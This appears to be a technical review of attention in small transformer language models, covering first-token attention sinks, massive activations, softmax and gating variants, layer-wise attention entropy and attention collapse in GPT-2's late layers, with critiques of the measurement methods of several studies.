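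*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measures how much each word in a ten-word window contributes to the prediction through each layer. The window slides along the text one word at a time, so each word appears at every position, which separates the effect of position from the effect of the word itself. In all the models tested, the most recent words mattered more in deeper layers. Words at the start of the window also had some extra importance in early layers. Over short distances, later layers therefore depended more on nearby text than early layers did. The study can't show whether early layers ignore text 100 words back, because its windows are only ten words long.

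*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) trained models with 120 and 350 million parameters, in which some layers attend only to a fixed window and others attend to all earlier tokens but receive no position information. It compared the residual streams of tokens close together with those of tokens 4,096 positions apart. The extra similarity between neighbours grew smoothly after each windowed layer, by about the same amount in both sizes. Local influence therefore builds up throughout these networks, although the windows themselves encourage this.

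*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses the model closest to GPT-2 small. It trains the same architecture from scratch with attention windows of 1 to 256 tokens, and compares models in which all, half or none of the heads are local. This varies how many heads are local but not which layers they are in. A direct test would train the same small model twice, once with narrow windows in the early layers and once with them in the late layers, but none of these four studies does this.

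## Pythia-410M: broad attention first, first-token attention in the middle, local attention last

Attention to the first token is usually strongest in the middle layers, which complicates comparisons of early and late layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) centres on this attention and describes a pattern that is nearly the reverse of the common claim. In roughly the first 20% of a model's layers, attention is broad. From about 20% to 85% of the depth, many heads give much of their attention to the first token. In the remaining layers, attention becomes local, and some heads attend mainly to the current or previous token. The researchers call these phases mixing, compression and refinement.

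The smallest model studied, Pythia-410M, has 24 layers. From layer 5 to about layer 20, its heads attend strongly to the first token, whatever the text. The last phase, local attention, occupies the remaining layers, about three in all.

### Sink score and sink rate

A head's sink score for a token is the average attention it gives that token. For the first token, this is the same as the first-token share. A layer's sink rate is the proportion of its heads with a sink score of at least 0.3. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of measure in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, but calculated it over all of a model's heads at once. They note that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

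A threshold of 0.3 works well for long texts. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the length Gu and colleagues used, has a sink score of only 0.07. But over nine tokens, the same head would score 0.31 and count as having a sink.

The sink rate is also a poor measure of how strong the sinks are. If every head in a layer gives 31% of its attention to the first token, the sink rate is 100%. If half the heads give it 90% and the other half 25%, the sink rate is only 50%, even though the first token receives almost twice as much attention overall.

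### Evidence for the three phases

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran Pythia-410M and five larger models on about 7,500 maths word problems. The middle phase is the clearest, because the sink rate rises steeply within a few layers. Tests on computer code, web text and other maths problems gave very similar results.

For the first phase, the researchers averaged the entropy of the attention rows in each layer. Across the models, this average was around 0.7 to 0.75 in the first layers and then dropped abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4. Their formula is for raw entropy, but a head that split its attention evenly between just two tokens would have a raw entropy of about 0.7. They describe the first layers as diffuse, which makes sense only if the values are fractions of the maximum entropy.

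A value of 0.7 does not show that a head attends to distant text. The heads in GPT-2 small whose attention decays slowly would score about the same on a text of 1,000 tokens, even though they give more weight to the last 50 tokens. The broad attention in Pythia-410M's first phase is therefore compatible with the finding that early layers in Pythia-2.8B depend mainly on nearby text.

GPT-2 small partly fits this pattern. Its first layer attends broadly, and its attention to the first token is strongest in layers 3 to 10. But layers 3 and 4 also have some of the shortest attention distances when the first token is excluded, so they can be classed as middle-phase layers based on their total attention or as local layers based on their attention to the other tokens.

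The phases also differ in how much they depend on the text. Among 20,000 educational web texts run through Pythia-410M, the texts that produced the strongest sinks hardly differed from those that produced the weakest in the entropy of the early layers. They differed considerably in attention to the first token in the middle and last layers. A heatmap of one text is therefore a better guide to how broadly the early layers attend than to how strong the later sinks are.

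Pythia-410M showed this organisation early in training, by step 1,000 of 143,000. The researchers examined no checkpoint between steps 1 and 1,000, and they used a single prompt for this test, so the exact timing is unknown. Gu and colleagues saw sinks emerge at a similar point, between steps 1,000 and 2,000, in a 60-million-parameter model they trained themselves.

### How the first token becomes a sink

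The mechanism has several steps, and some of the measurements come from models larger than Pythia-410M.

1. The first token can attend only to itself. Its vector therefore depends on that token alone, and the rest of the text can't change it.
2. In certain layers, the feed-forward part adds a very large vector to the residual stream at this position. Most of its length comes from a few entries, which researchers call massive activations. Across the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested, the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.
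3. The large vector stays in the residual stream. Each later layer rescales it to a standard size before computing attention. This preserves the few dominant entries and shrinks the rest, so the vector points in a distinctive direction.
4. Heads can easily turn this direction into a key that most queries match. The softmax then gives the first token a large weight.
5. The first token's value vector is short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

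The first token can get a high attention score even if its key is short. In LLaMA3 8B, a larger model from Meta, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key was shorter than other keys but pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the query has length 1, a key of length 4 at a cosine of 0.6 scores 2.4, while a key of length 10 at a cosine of 0.05 scores only 0.5.

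The last step matters most for interpreting attention plots. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other value vectors have length 1, its output can have a length of at most 0.19. Without the sink, the output could be as long as 1. A bright first column therefore means that the head contributes little at those positions. This is also why induction heads attend to the first token when a text contains no repetition.

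*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. Among the tokens in the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little the rest of the time.

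A layer whose heads attend mostly to the first token can still do useful computation, because its feed-forward part still runs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors after each layer of several models. Accuracy was highest between 25% and 75% of the depth, mostly in the phase dominated by attention sinks. Next-token predictions kept improving through the final layer, most sharply in the last phase.

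### What compression means

The middle phase takes its name from a measure of the token vectors rather than of attention. Put the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix, one per row. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with the first. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular component accounts for at least this share of the matrix's squared size:

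(c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M / R

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then M is 10,000, R is 99 and c is about 101. Even if α is 0, one component accounts for at least 99% of the total, so the matrix looks almost completely compressed.

However, this would be true even if the other 99 vectors had nothing in common with one another. The measure shows that one vector dominates, and the rest of the text may be represented in as much detail as before. (Low rank in the attention matrices themselves, which a later section covers, is a different matter.)

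### Removing the large vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the large vector causes the sinks by deleting only what the feed-forward part adds at the first position. The result was clearest in LLaMA3 8B, where a deletion in layer 0 alone kept the first token's vector within twice the length of the others. Normally it grows to a hundred or more times their length. The sink rate dropped from its usual 85% to 100% to 0 throughout the model, and the compression disappeared.

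This is strong evidence for that model, but that model has about 20 times as many parameters as Pythia-410M. Pythia-410M builds up its large vector in more than one stage, so the researchers had to delete the feed-forward output at layer 0 and at layers 5 to 7 to eliminate the compression. Deleting only one stage reduced it.

In a second experiment on Pythia-410M, the researchers limited the size of the largest entries in the first token's vector. Lower limits generally weakened the attention sinks, but the effect on sinks was less predictable than the effect on compression. The caption of their plot gives the opposite direction for compression, apparently by mistake. They also report that sinks in other models sometimes persist after the compression has gone.

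Correlations across the six models support the same conclusion. From one layer to the next, changes in the length of the first vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy of the token vectors, but only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate. The large vector explains compression almost by definition, whereas attention to the first token also depends on how each head's queries and keys use that vector.

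### Softmax and leftover attention

The mechanism explains how a trained model produces a sink, but not why training leads to one. Gu and colleagues looked for the cause by training many versions of a model with about 60 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. The standard version has ten layers with eight heads each, and 18% of these heads have a sink at the first token.

Their explanation is that softmax doesn't let a head attend to nothing, and a token with a short value vector is a convenient place for the attention it doesn't need. They tested this by changing how the model computes attention:

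| Attention in the 60-million-parameter model | Heads with a sink at the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an extra learned value but no key | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid weights, rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid weights, not rescaled | 0.4% | 3.70 |

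When the model had an extra key, the sink moved there, and 73% of heads gave that key at least 30% of their attention. The extra key adds nothing to the output, so the heads evidently use it only to dispose of leftover attention. The sigmoid function turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero, and the sink almost disappears. It returns if the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Without rescaling, the sink rate also fell in a model with one billion parameters, from 45% to 2.5%, although the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

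The version with the extra key had no massive activations either. A sink therefore doesn't require a huge vector if the model can get an easily matched key and a near-zero value from something other than a token, which an ordinary model can't do.

Other experiments help explain why the sink is usually the first token. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved mostly to the second. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), Kaul, Ma and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another freely, and the fifth token became the sink. With an ordinary causal mask, the first token has an advantage because every later token can attend to it.

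The first token's content has little effect on whether it becomes an attention sink. Sinks still form in sequences of random tokens and in models without position embeddings. But in LLaMA and Mistral models, the sink vanishes if a text consists of one token repeated many times. These models don't add position embeddings to the token vectors, so every position in such a text has the same vector, and all of them develop massive activations and share the attention. GPT-2 XL does add learned position embeddings, which distinguish the repeated tokens, and 62% of its heads keep their sink.

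Gu and colleagues found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has about a thirtieth of the parameters of Pythia-410M. Sinks became weak or disappeared with too little training data or a low learning rate.

### Protection against too much mixing

Barbero and colleagues offer a second explanation, for why inactive heads help a model. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing can make their vectors too similar to tell apart, but sinks slow this down. The influence of one token on another through two successive heads is proportional to the product of two attention weights. If sinks take 80% of the attention in both heads and reduce all other weights by the same proportion, that influence falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of what it would be without sinks.

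This account predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer sequences, because those sequences contain more tokens to mix. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same total number of tokens but varied the sequence length. The models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer sequences had many more. All the models reached similar losses.

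The result fits the prediction, but it also fits the account of Gu and colleagues. A longer text has more irrelevant tokens, so a head benefits more from a place to put unneeded attention. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns why an inactive head needs a sink under softmax and the other concerns why a model benefits from inactive heads.

The paper's most direct evidence about mixing comes from an experiment on Gemma 7B that changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors changed throughout the model. The change spread much further when the start token was removed beforehand.

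Removing a start token can also damage a model in other ways, which weakens this test. In the 120-million-parameter experiments, removing the start token from models trained with it always in first place cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma 7B may therefore reflect a model that no longer works properly. Attention plots can also mislead if they leave out a start token that the model was trained with, because the patterns can be completely different. A model trained without a fixed start token used whatever token came first as its sink, with a sink rate of 65%.

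Barbero and colleagues also examined Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which have 8 to 405 billion parameters, and describe the middle layers as the most active. This is hard to reconcile with a middle phase in which heads are mostly inactive. Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the phases of Pythia-410M may not occur in every model family.

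### Changing the softmax or adding a gate

Kaul and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on sequences of 256 tokens and counted how often the first token received more attention than any other. It did so 48.9% of the time, averaged over all heads and attending positions. As in Pythia-410M, the proportion started low, peaked in the middle layers and fell again towards the end.

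This measure is more lenient than the sink rate because a token can rank first with a small share of the attention. The researchers report both figures for GPT-2 medium, where the first token ranked first 76% of the time and received 52% of all attention. In GPT-2 small, it received a similar share, 57%.

They then retrained the small model with a modified softmax that allows the weights to sum to less than one:

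Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

Here sᵢⱼ is the score of token j for token i. The extra 1 works like a token that always has a score of 0 and adds nothing to the output. If a head can attend to 20 tokens and gives each a score of −6, the ordinary softmax gives each token 5% of the attention, even though all the scores are low. The modified version gives each token 0.24%, or 4.7% in total, so the head's output is close to zero without a sink.

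The first token now ranked first only 2.1% of the time. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed (31.6 instead of 31.9). A model of this size can therefore predict text well without the first-token column that dominates so many heatmaps.

Kaul and colleagues regard sinks and unusually large activations as separate problems, which seems to contradict Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. But their figures show that the large activations at the first position largely rose and fell with the sink, though those elsewhere do seem to have a separate cause. With the modified softmax, the largest entry at the first position fell from an average of 1,856 to 305, while at other positions it barely changed, from 267 to 259. They reduced the large entries at other positions with a new training method, OrthoAdam. Used alone, it left the first token's largest entry at 1,420, and the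 first token still ranked first in attention 36.5% of the time.

Together with the extra-key experiment, this suggests that a model develops the huge first vector during training if it needs a sink, and that this vector creates the sink once the model is trained.

A modified softmax does not always remove sinks. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are much larger, replace the extra 1 with a number that each head learns. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, these models still have first-token sinks, particularly in the middle layers.

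Another option is to put a gate after the attention step. The model multiplies each entry of a head's output by a computed number between 0 and 1, so it can switch the head off regardless of which tokens the head attends to. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) compared models of about 450 million parameters with and without these gates. The average attention to the first token was 25.8% without gates and 0.9% with them, and perplexity improved slightly, from 14.79 to 14.64. The gated model also had no clear compression phase.

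Gates make attention plots harder to interpret in one respect. In a model without gates, a bright first column is a sign that a head is nearly inactive. But a gated head could attend sharply to the previous token while its gate blocks the output, and its attention matrix would look just like a working previous-token head's.

### Local attention and rising entropy in the last layers

Su's model without gates follows the same three phases, but for the last one Su reports a sudden rise in attention entropy as the sinks fade, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe a shift to sharp, local patterns. Both can be true, because a strong sink can have lower entropy than a sharp local pattern. Three invented heads, one for each phase, illustrate this at the hundredth token of a text. The early head attends evenly to all 100 tokens. The middle head gives 90% of its attention to the first token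 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The late head gives 10% to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the last five.

| | Early head | Middle head | Late head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4.61 | 0.78 | 1.77 |
| Mean distance | 49.5 | 94.0 | 11.7 |
| Entropy without the first token | 4.60 | 4.60 | 1.61 |
| Mean distance without the first token | 49.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |

Entropy more than doubles from the middle head to the late one, although the late head attends almost entirely to the last five tokens. If the first token is excluded, entropy falls between those two heads, and the early and middle heads look identical. The first row alone could therefore be misread as showing that attention becomes diffuse again at the end.

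This reconciliation has limits. A perfect previous-token head has zero entropy, so a layer of such heads would have lower entropy than the sinks before it. If Su's last layers contain sharp heads, they must also contain broader ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that only one of their models, Bloom 1.7B, returned to broad mixing at the end. They attribute this to its lack of rotary position embeddings, which make sharp positional patterns easier to form. Su's model has rotary embeddings and its entropy still rises, so their explanation may not cover every case.

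The evidence for local attention in Pythia-410M's late layers is also weaker than the evidence for its sinks. It consists mainly of plots of individual heads and a measure that compares attention to the first token with attention to the current token (the diagonal). On this measure, some heads in the middle and late layers attend to the current token, and others divide their attention between the current token and the first. Neither study reports attention distance by layer, with and without the first token, which would show how local the last phase is.

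## Small models of 2025 and 2026: attention entropy by layer

In Pythia-410M, attention is broad in the first layers and then narrows as many heads focus on the first token. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured attention by layer in newer models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their results do not give a single depth profile, partly because the studies used different models and measured different things.

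Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, measured attention entropy to decide which heads to run several times in a new training method. Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, looked for internal signs of unreliable answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, used attention to estimate which steps of a model's written reasoning matter for its answer.

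| | Chen and colleagues | Adeseye and colleagues | Dong and Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Base versions of Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B-it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | A model based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Text | 100 prompts from each of 11 tasks, with task averages of 78 to 3,760 tokens | Answers to 790 questions, with model averages of 26 to 431 tokens | Step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems |
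| Attending tokens | Last token of the prompt | Each newly generated token | All tokens in a reasoning step |
| What they averaged | Entropies of single heads | Entropies of single heads | Attention weights, over heads and tokens |
| First token | Kept | No removal described | No removal described |
| Length normalisation | Entropy divided by log of the text length | None | Not applicable (counts of steps) |
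| Reported profile | Fall, rise, decline, rise, decline | Different in each model | Layers 0–13 alternate between local and global, layers 14–27 are global |

### Where attention is broadest

Chen and colleagues group the changes in entropy into three phases, which they found in all three models and on all 11 tasks. Entropy falls sharply in the first layers, rises gradually and then declines in the middle layers, and rises again near the end before a final decline. Attention therefore becomes more diffuse with depth in only two of these five stretches.

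The figures from Adeseye and colleagues for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, match this shape. (Their layer numbers start at 1, so the numbers here are one lower.) The five layers with the lowest entropy, from 1.015 to 1.378, are 1, 2, 12, 13 and 15. The five with the highest, from 2.321 to 2.787, are 0 and 6 to 9. Layer 14 is in neither group, so its entropy must lie between 1.378 and 2.321. Entropy therefore rises from 1.171 in layer 13 to a peak in layer 14, then falls to 1.378 in layer 15. The two studies used different versions of the model and different texts, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern holds for this model.

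If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 2.787 is what a head would have if it spread its attention evenly over 16 tokens, and 1.015 corresponds to about three tokens. The other models have their extremes elsewhere:

| Model | Layers | Narrowest layer (entropy) | Broadest layer (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2 (1.015) | 0 (2.787) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 17 (1.313) | 8 (3.048) |
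| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 0 (1.196) | 7 (2.447) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 24 (0.836) | 1 (3.153) |

None of the four models has its broadest attention in the second half of the network, but their early layers differ. The first layer has the broadest attention in the Llama model and the narrowest in the DeepSeek model, so a sharp fall in entropy at the start is not a general rule for small models.

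Chen and colleagues regard the entropy pattern as a property of the architecture. Their two Qwen3 models differ in size but have the same number of layers and heads, and the entropies of their individual heads form very similar patterns. Llama-3.2-1B has a different arrangement of layers and heads and a different pattern. The comparison gives some support to this view, but the two Qwen3 models also belong to the same model family, so similar training could explain the resemblance.

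Chen and colleagues describe the low-entropy heads in Qwen3-0.6B as attention sinks or as heads that focus on nearby tokens. Because they kept the first token in their measurements, either kind could explain the early fall in entropy.

### Longer texts raise the entropy

Adeseye and colleagues also compared attention entropy in the first and last fifths of each answer. Entropy rose in all four models, and they conclude that attention spreads out as an answer gets longer. But they did not normalise the entropies, and the maximum possible entropy rises with every token.

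Their average prompt and answer lengths allow a rough correction. The average Llama prompt has 46 tokens and the average answer 360, so the middle of the first fifth is at about position 82 and the middle of the last fifth at about position 370. Dividing by the logarithms of these positions gives 0.33 and 0.36. For all four models, the results are:

| Model | Raw entropy, first and last fifth | Approximate normalised entropy |
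|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.453, 2.119 | 0.33, 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.053, 2.621 | 0.59, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.766, 2.050 | 0.60, 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.533, 2.248 | 0.37, 0.37 |

The general increase disappears when attention is measured relative to the available text. By that measure, attention becomes slightly broader in the Llama model, slightly narrower in the Gemma and DeepSeek models, and stays about the same in Qwen3-1.7B. These small differences may not be real, because the correction uses average lengths and individual answers vary a lot. The correction also affects comparisons between models. Adeseye and colleagues call the DeepSeek model's attention concentrated, but its answers average only 26 tokens, and relative to that length its attention is among the broadest of the four.

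The locations of a model's broadest and narrowest layers are more reliable than the differences between models, because every layer of a model processes the same texts, and dividing two layers' entropies by the same number does not change which one is larger.

The same caution applies to Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids, and measured the raw entropy of attention from the last input grid. On the two puzzles they selected, entropy started between 4 and 4.4 and fell in the final layers. In the TruthfulQA measurement of the same base model, the layer with the broadest attention reached only 3.153. The grid prompts contain several examples and are probably much longer, which could explain much of the difference, although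 fine-tuning may also have contributed.

Attention is narrower in the late layers of Qwen3-1.7B in both measurements, although their entropy levels differ. Nishat and colleagues chose their puzzles because the models learned to solve them when trained on large grids but not when trained on small ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the entropy curves after the two kinds of training were nearly identical, even though only the version trained on large grids solved the puzzles. The researchers present the results as case studies and warn against drawing general conclusions.

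### What the broad heads contribute

Chen and colleagues looked for heads in Qwen3-0.6B with consistently broad or narrow attention. Across all 11 tasks, normalised entropy stayed above 0.5 in heads 0.0, 0.6, 0.11 and 1.5, and below 0.06 in heads 3.8, 24.1 and 27.3.

A normalised entropy of 0.5 equals the entropy of even attention over √N tokens in a text of N tokens, such as 10 tokens out of 100, so a head can pass the threshold while giving most of the text little or no attention. In the example heatmaps, the four broad heads attend to selected words throughout a problem, and many of these words are relevant to the solution.

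When Chen and colleagues switched off these four broad heads, the score on a set of school maths problems (GSM8K) fell from 32 to 7, and on a harder set (MATH-500) from 27 to 5. Switching off the three narrow heads reduced the scores only to 29 and 25. With each of four random sets of heads switched off instead, the model scored between 27 and 37 on GSM8K and between 20 and 25 on MATH-500. Switching off the broad heads had a smaller effect on retrieving information from a long text, where the score fell from 81 to 69.

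The experiment shows that the model depends on these heads, but not that their breadth matters. Three of the four are in layer 0, and earlier experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia showed that models are exceptionally sensitive to changes in their first layer. The random sets together contain only one head from that layer. One of them also includes head 1.5, a broad head that Chen and colleagues intended to exclude, and switching off that set had little effect. The damage therefore probably came mainly from the three heads in layer 0. A better control would switch off three narrower heads from the same layer.

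Broad attention can also be left over from the start of training. Chen and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with 573 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens. In its first layer, the normalised entropy of every head stayed close to 1, the value for even attention, throughout training. The layer-0 heads of Qwen3-0.6B vary more, and only three of the 16 stayed above 0.5 on every task. So the first layer need not stay this broad, but the experiment doesn't show whether longer training, different data or a different design would narrow it.

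In the other layers of the 573-million-parameter model, the heads' attention became narrower and differed more from head to head. This change came early in the deep layers and more slowly in the shallow ones. The layers' ranking by entropy stayed roughly the same during early training, so their relative breadth emerged before the heads had fully specialised.

### Reach measured in reasoning steps

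Dong and Fan's claim that later layers are global concerns how far back attention reaches in a chain of reasoning. They divided each chain into labelled steps, such as a calculation or a check, and used the attention of one layer at a time to select the important steps:

1. For every token in a step, each head's largest weight on any token of an earlier step gives a score. The average of these scores over heads and tokens is the attention between the two steps.
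2. Starting from the last step, the procedure keeps the earlier steps with the most attention until together they pass a set share of the total, here 10%.
3. It repeats this from each step it has kept, and removes all the steps that it never reaches.

The number of steps the procedure removes indicates how far attention jumps. In a 12-step chain, if every step attends mainly to the one before it, the procedure visits all 12 and removes none. If the last step attends mainly to the first, the procedure removes the ten in between. On average, it removed 5.82 steps with layer 0 and only 0.41 with layer 1, and the average kept alternating between high and low up to layer 13. From layer 14 on, the average was always above 8, with a maximum of 11.06.

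Layer 0 has the lowest attention entropy in the DeepSeek model, but the same layer in Dong and Fan's related model reaches back over several steps. These findings may be compatible, because attention can reach far and still have low entropy, as head 5.1 in GPT-2 small shows. The texts also differed in length, since the TruthfulQA answers were short and the reasoning chains were long.

Attention sinks could also explain the global pattern in the later layers. In Dong and Fan's method, the question is the first step, so it presumably contains the token that serves as the sink. If heads give that token a large weight by default, the procedure jumps straight to the question and removes everything in between. Heads that were drawing information from the question would produce the same result. Repeating the analysis without the first token would help distinguish these explanations.

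The low threshold also gives the dominant heads a lot of influence. Suppose 60% of a layer's heads attend entirely to the question and 40% entirely to the previous step. The question alone passes the 10% threshold, so the layer counts as global. If the percentages are reversed, it counts as local. Some of the alternation between neighbouring layers could therefore come from modest shifts in the mix of heads.

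### Averaging heads before measuring entropy

Dong and Fan average attention weights over heads before calculating entropy, while the other two studies calculate each head's entropy and then average the results. These methods can give different values. Suppose one head puts all its weight on the first token and another puts all of it on the fifth. Each head has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. But the average of their attention maps puts half the weight on each token and has an entropy of one bit (0.69 nats).

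The entropy of an averaged map is never lower than the average entropy of the heads. For one attending token, let Aₕⱼ be the weight that head h gives to token j, K the number of heads and Āⱼ the average weight over heads. The difference between the two entropies is

H(Ā) − (1/K) Σₕ H(Aₕ) = (1/K) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕⱼ log(Aₕⱼ / Āⱼ)

The right side measures how much the heads' weights differ. Since log x is at most x − 1, the sum over j for each head is at least 1 − Σⱼ Āⱼ, which is zero because the average weights add up to 1. The right side therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the heads have the same weights. It can't exceed log K, because no head's weight is more than K times the average.

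That upper limit is large compared with the entropies of real layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads per layer. If each head attended to a different single token, every head would have zero entropy, but the averaged map would have an entropy of log 32, or 3.47, well above the 2.787 of the model's broadest layer.

Averaging attention maps across heads can also create a trend in entropy with depth. For example, two layers might have 16 heads each. In the first, every head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to another token, different for each head. In the second, the percentages are reversed. Every head in both layers has an entropy of 0.33, but the averaged map has an entropy of 0.60 in the first layer and 2.82 in the second. If attention sinks weaken towards the end of a model, averaged maps can therefore make the last layers look diffuse even if no head's attention has become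 broader.

Researchers still use averaged maps. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, average the weights of all heads before taking the entropy. They use the entropy to choose a layer whose predictions help correct those of the last layer. Their models have at least seven billion parameters, but the mathematics is the same for small ones. The layer with the highest entropy may be the one whose heads differ most in where they attend, rather than the one whose heads attend most broadly. The entropy may still be useful for choosing a layer. A low value is easier to interpret, because an averaged map can be narrow only if the heads are narrow on average and attend to largely the same tokens.

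Averaging entropies avoids the inflation but still hides differences between heads. Adeseye and colleagues calculated an index of how unevenly the heads in a layer behave. Layer 0, which also has the broadest attention, had the highest index of the ten Llama layers for which they list it, so its mean entropy may describe few of its heads well.

### Averaging attention over texts

The same formula applies to texts if h stands for a text instead of a head. A head that attends to a different single token in each of ten texts has an entropy of 0 in every text, but its averaged map has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30. Averaging does not change the entropy of a previous-token head.

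Averaging attention over many texts blurs the patterns of heads that respond to content but preserves those of heads that follow position. In GPT-2 small, many heads in the first layers depend more on position than on content. Heatmaps averaged over many sentences could show clear patterns in early layers and diffuse ones in later layers, even if the heads in both were equally focused within each sentence. Chen et al. and Adeseye et al. avoid this effect by calculating entropy for each text before averaging.

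## GPT-2 models with collapsed attention in their later layers

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, but not whether different tokens attend to different places. Approximate rank is a better measure of that, because an attention matrix whose rows are all alike has rank 1. Sanyal and colleagues used it on GPT-2 models of several sizes and found late layers where every head's attention matrix had a rank close to 1. They call this loss of structure attention collapse, and a layer where it affects every head a lazy layer. Their study is the strongest evidence that attention in late layers loses its structure.

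### Measuring the collapse

The measurement has four steps.

1. Run the model on 100 sequences of 100 tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.
2. For each head and sequence, count the singular components needed to reach 90% of the attention matrix's squared size.
3. Average this count over the 100 sequences.
4. Take the highest average among the heads of each layer.

Because of the last step, a low result means that every other head in the layer ranks at least as low, but a high result is much less informative, since one head can produce it while all the others have collapsed.

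In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, 22 of the last 24 layers were near rank 1. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, only 3 of the last 12 were. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that collapse gets worse as models grow, but XL also trained on fewer tokens. Both models trained for 100,000 steps, with batches of 394,000 tokens for medium and 128,000 for XL, so medium processed about 39 billion tokens (111 per parameter) and XL about 13 billion (fewer than 9 per parameter). Either XL's larger size or its fewer training tokens could explain the difference.

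The result does not depend much on the text or the threshold. The same collapse occurred on a second collection of web text, and the ranks of the lazy layers in GPT-2 medium and large barely changed when the threshold varied from 80% to 95%.

They also examined models that other groups had trained. About 58% of the heads in OLMo 1B and Cerebras-GPT 2.7B were near rank 1, as were about half of those in a 3B-parameter Llama 3 model. Low-rank heads are common in small models, but these figures are for individual heads and do not show that whole late layers collapse.

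### Reusing the layers of a trained model

To find out whether lazy layers contain anything useful, Sanyal and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 small for 100,000 steps. They then built four-layer models, started them from different parts of the trained model or from random weights, and trained each for another 100,000 steps:

| Starting weights | Average rank of the copied layers | Final validation loss |
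|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.25 |
| Layers 0–3 | 8.40 | 3.22 |
| Layers 4–7 | 9.48 | 3.19 |
| Layers 8–11 | 1.22 | 3.23 |

The paper concludes that the last four layers helped no more than random weights, but the losses are very close. The loss with the last layers was 0.02 lower than with random weights, and the loss with the first layers was only 0.01 lower than with the last. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for these figures. In a separate test on a 16-layer GPT-2 medium, copying the attention weights alone lowered the loss from 2.86 to 2.84, and the paper treats that 0.02 difference as an improvement. The advantage of the middle layers is the clearest result in the table.

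Moving the layers could explain part of the difference. Layers 8–11 normally receive vectors that eight other layers have already processed, but in the four-layer model they receive the token embeddings. The move can't be the whole explanation, because the middle layers were also moved and still did best, although the last layers moved twice as far.

The researchers also trained half-depth versions of GPT-2 medium and large for 10,000 steps. Starting from late layers of the original models gave results close to those from random weights, while starting from early layers gave a clear advantage. But the medium version needed 12 layers, and only three of the last 12 layers in the original had rank 1. Most of the copied layers had therefore not fully collapsed, so their poor transfer needs another explanation.

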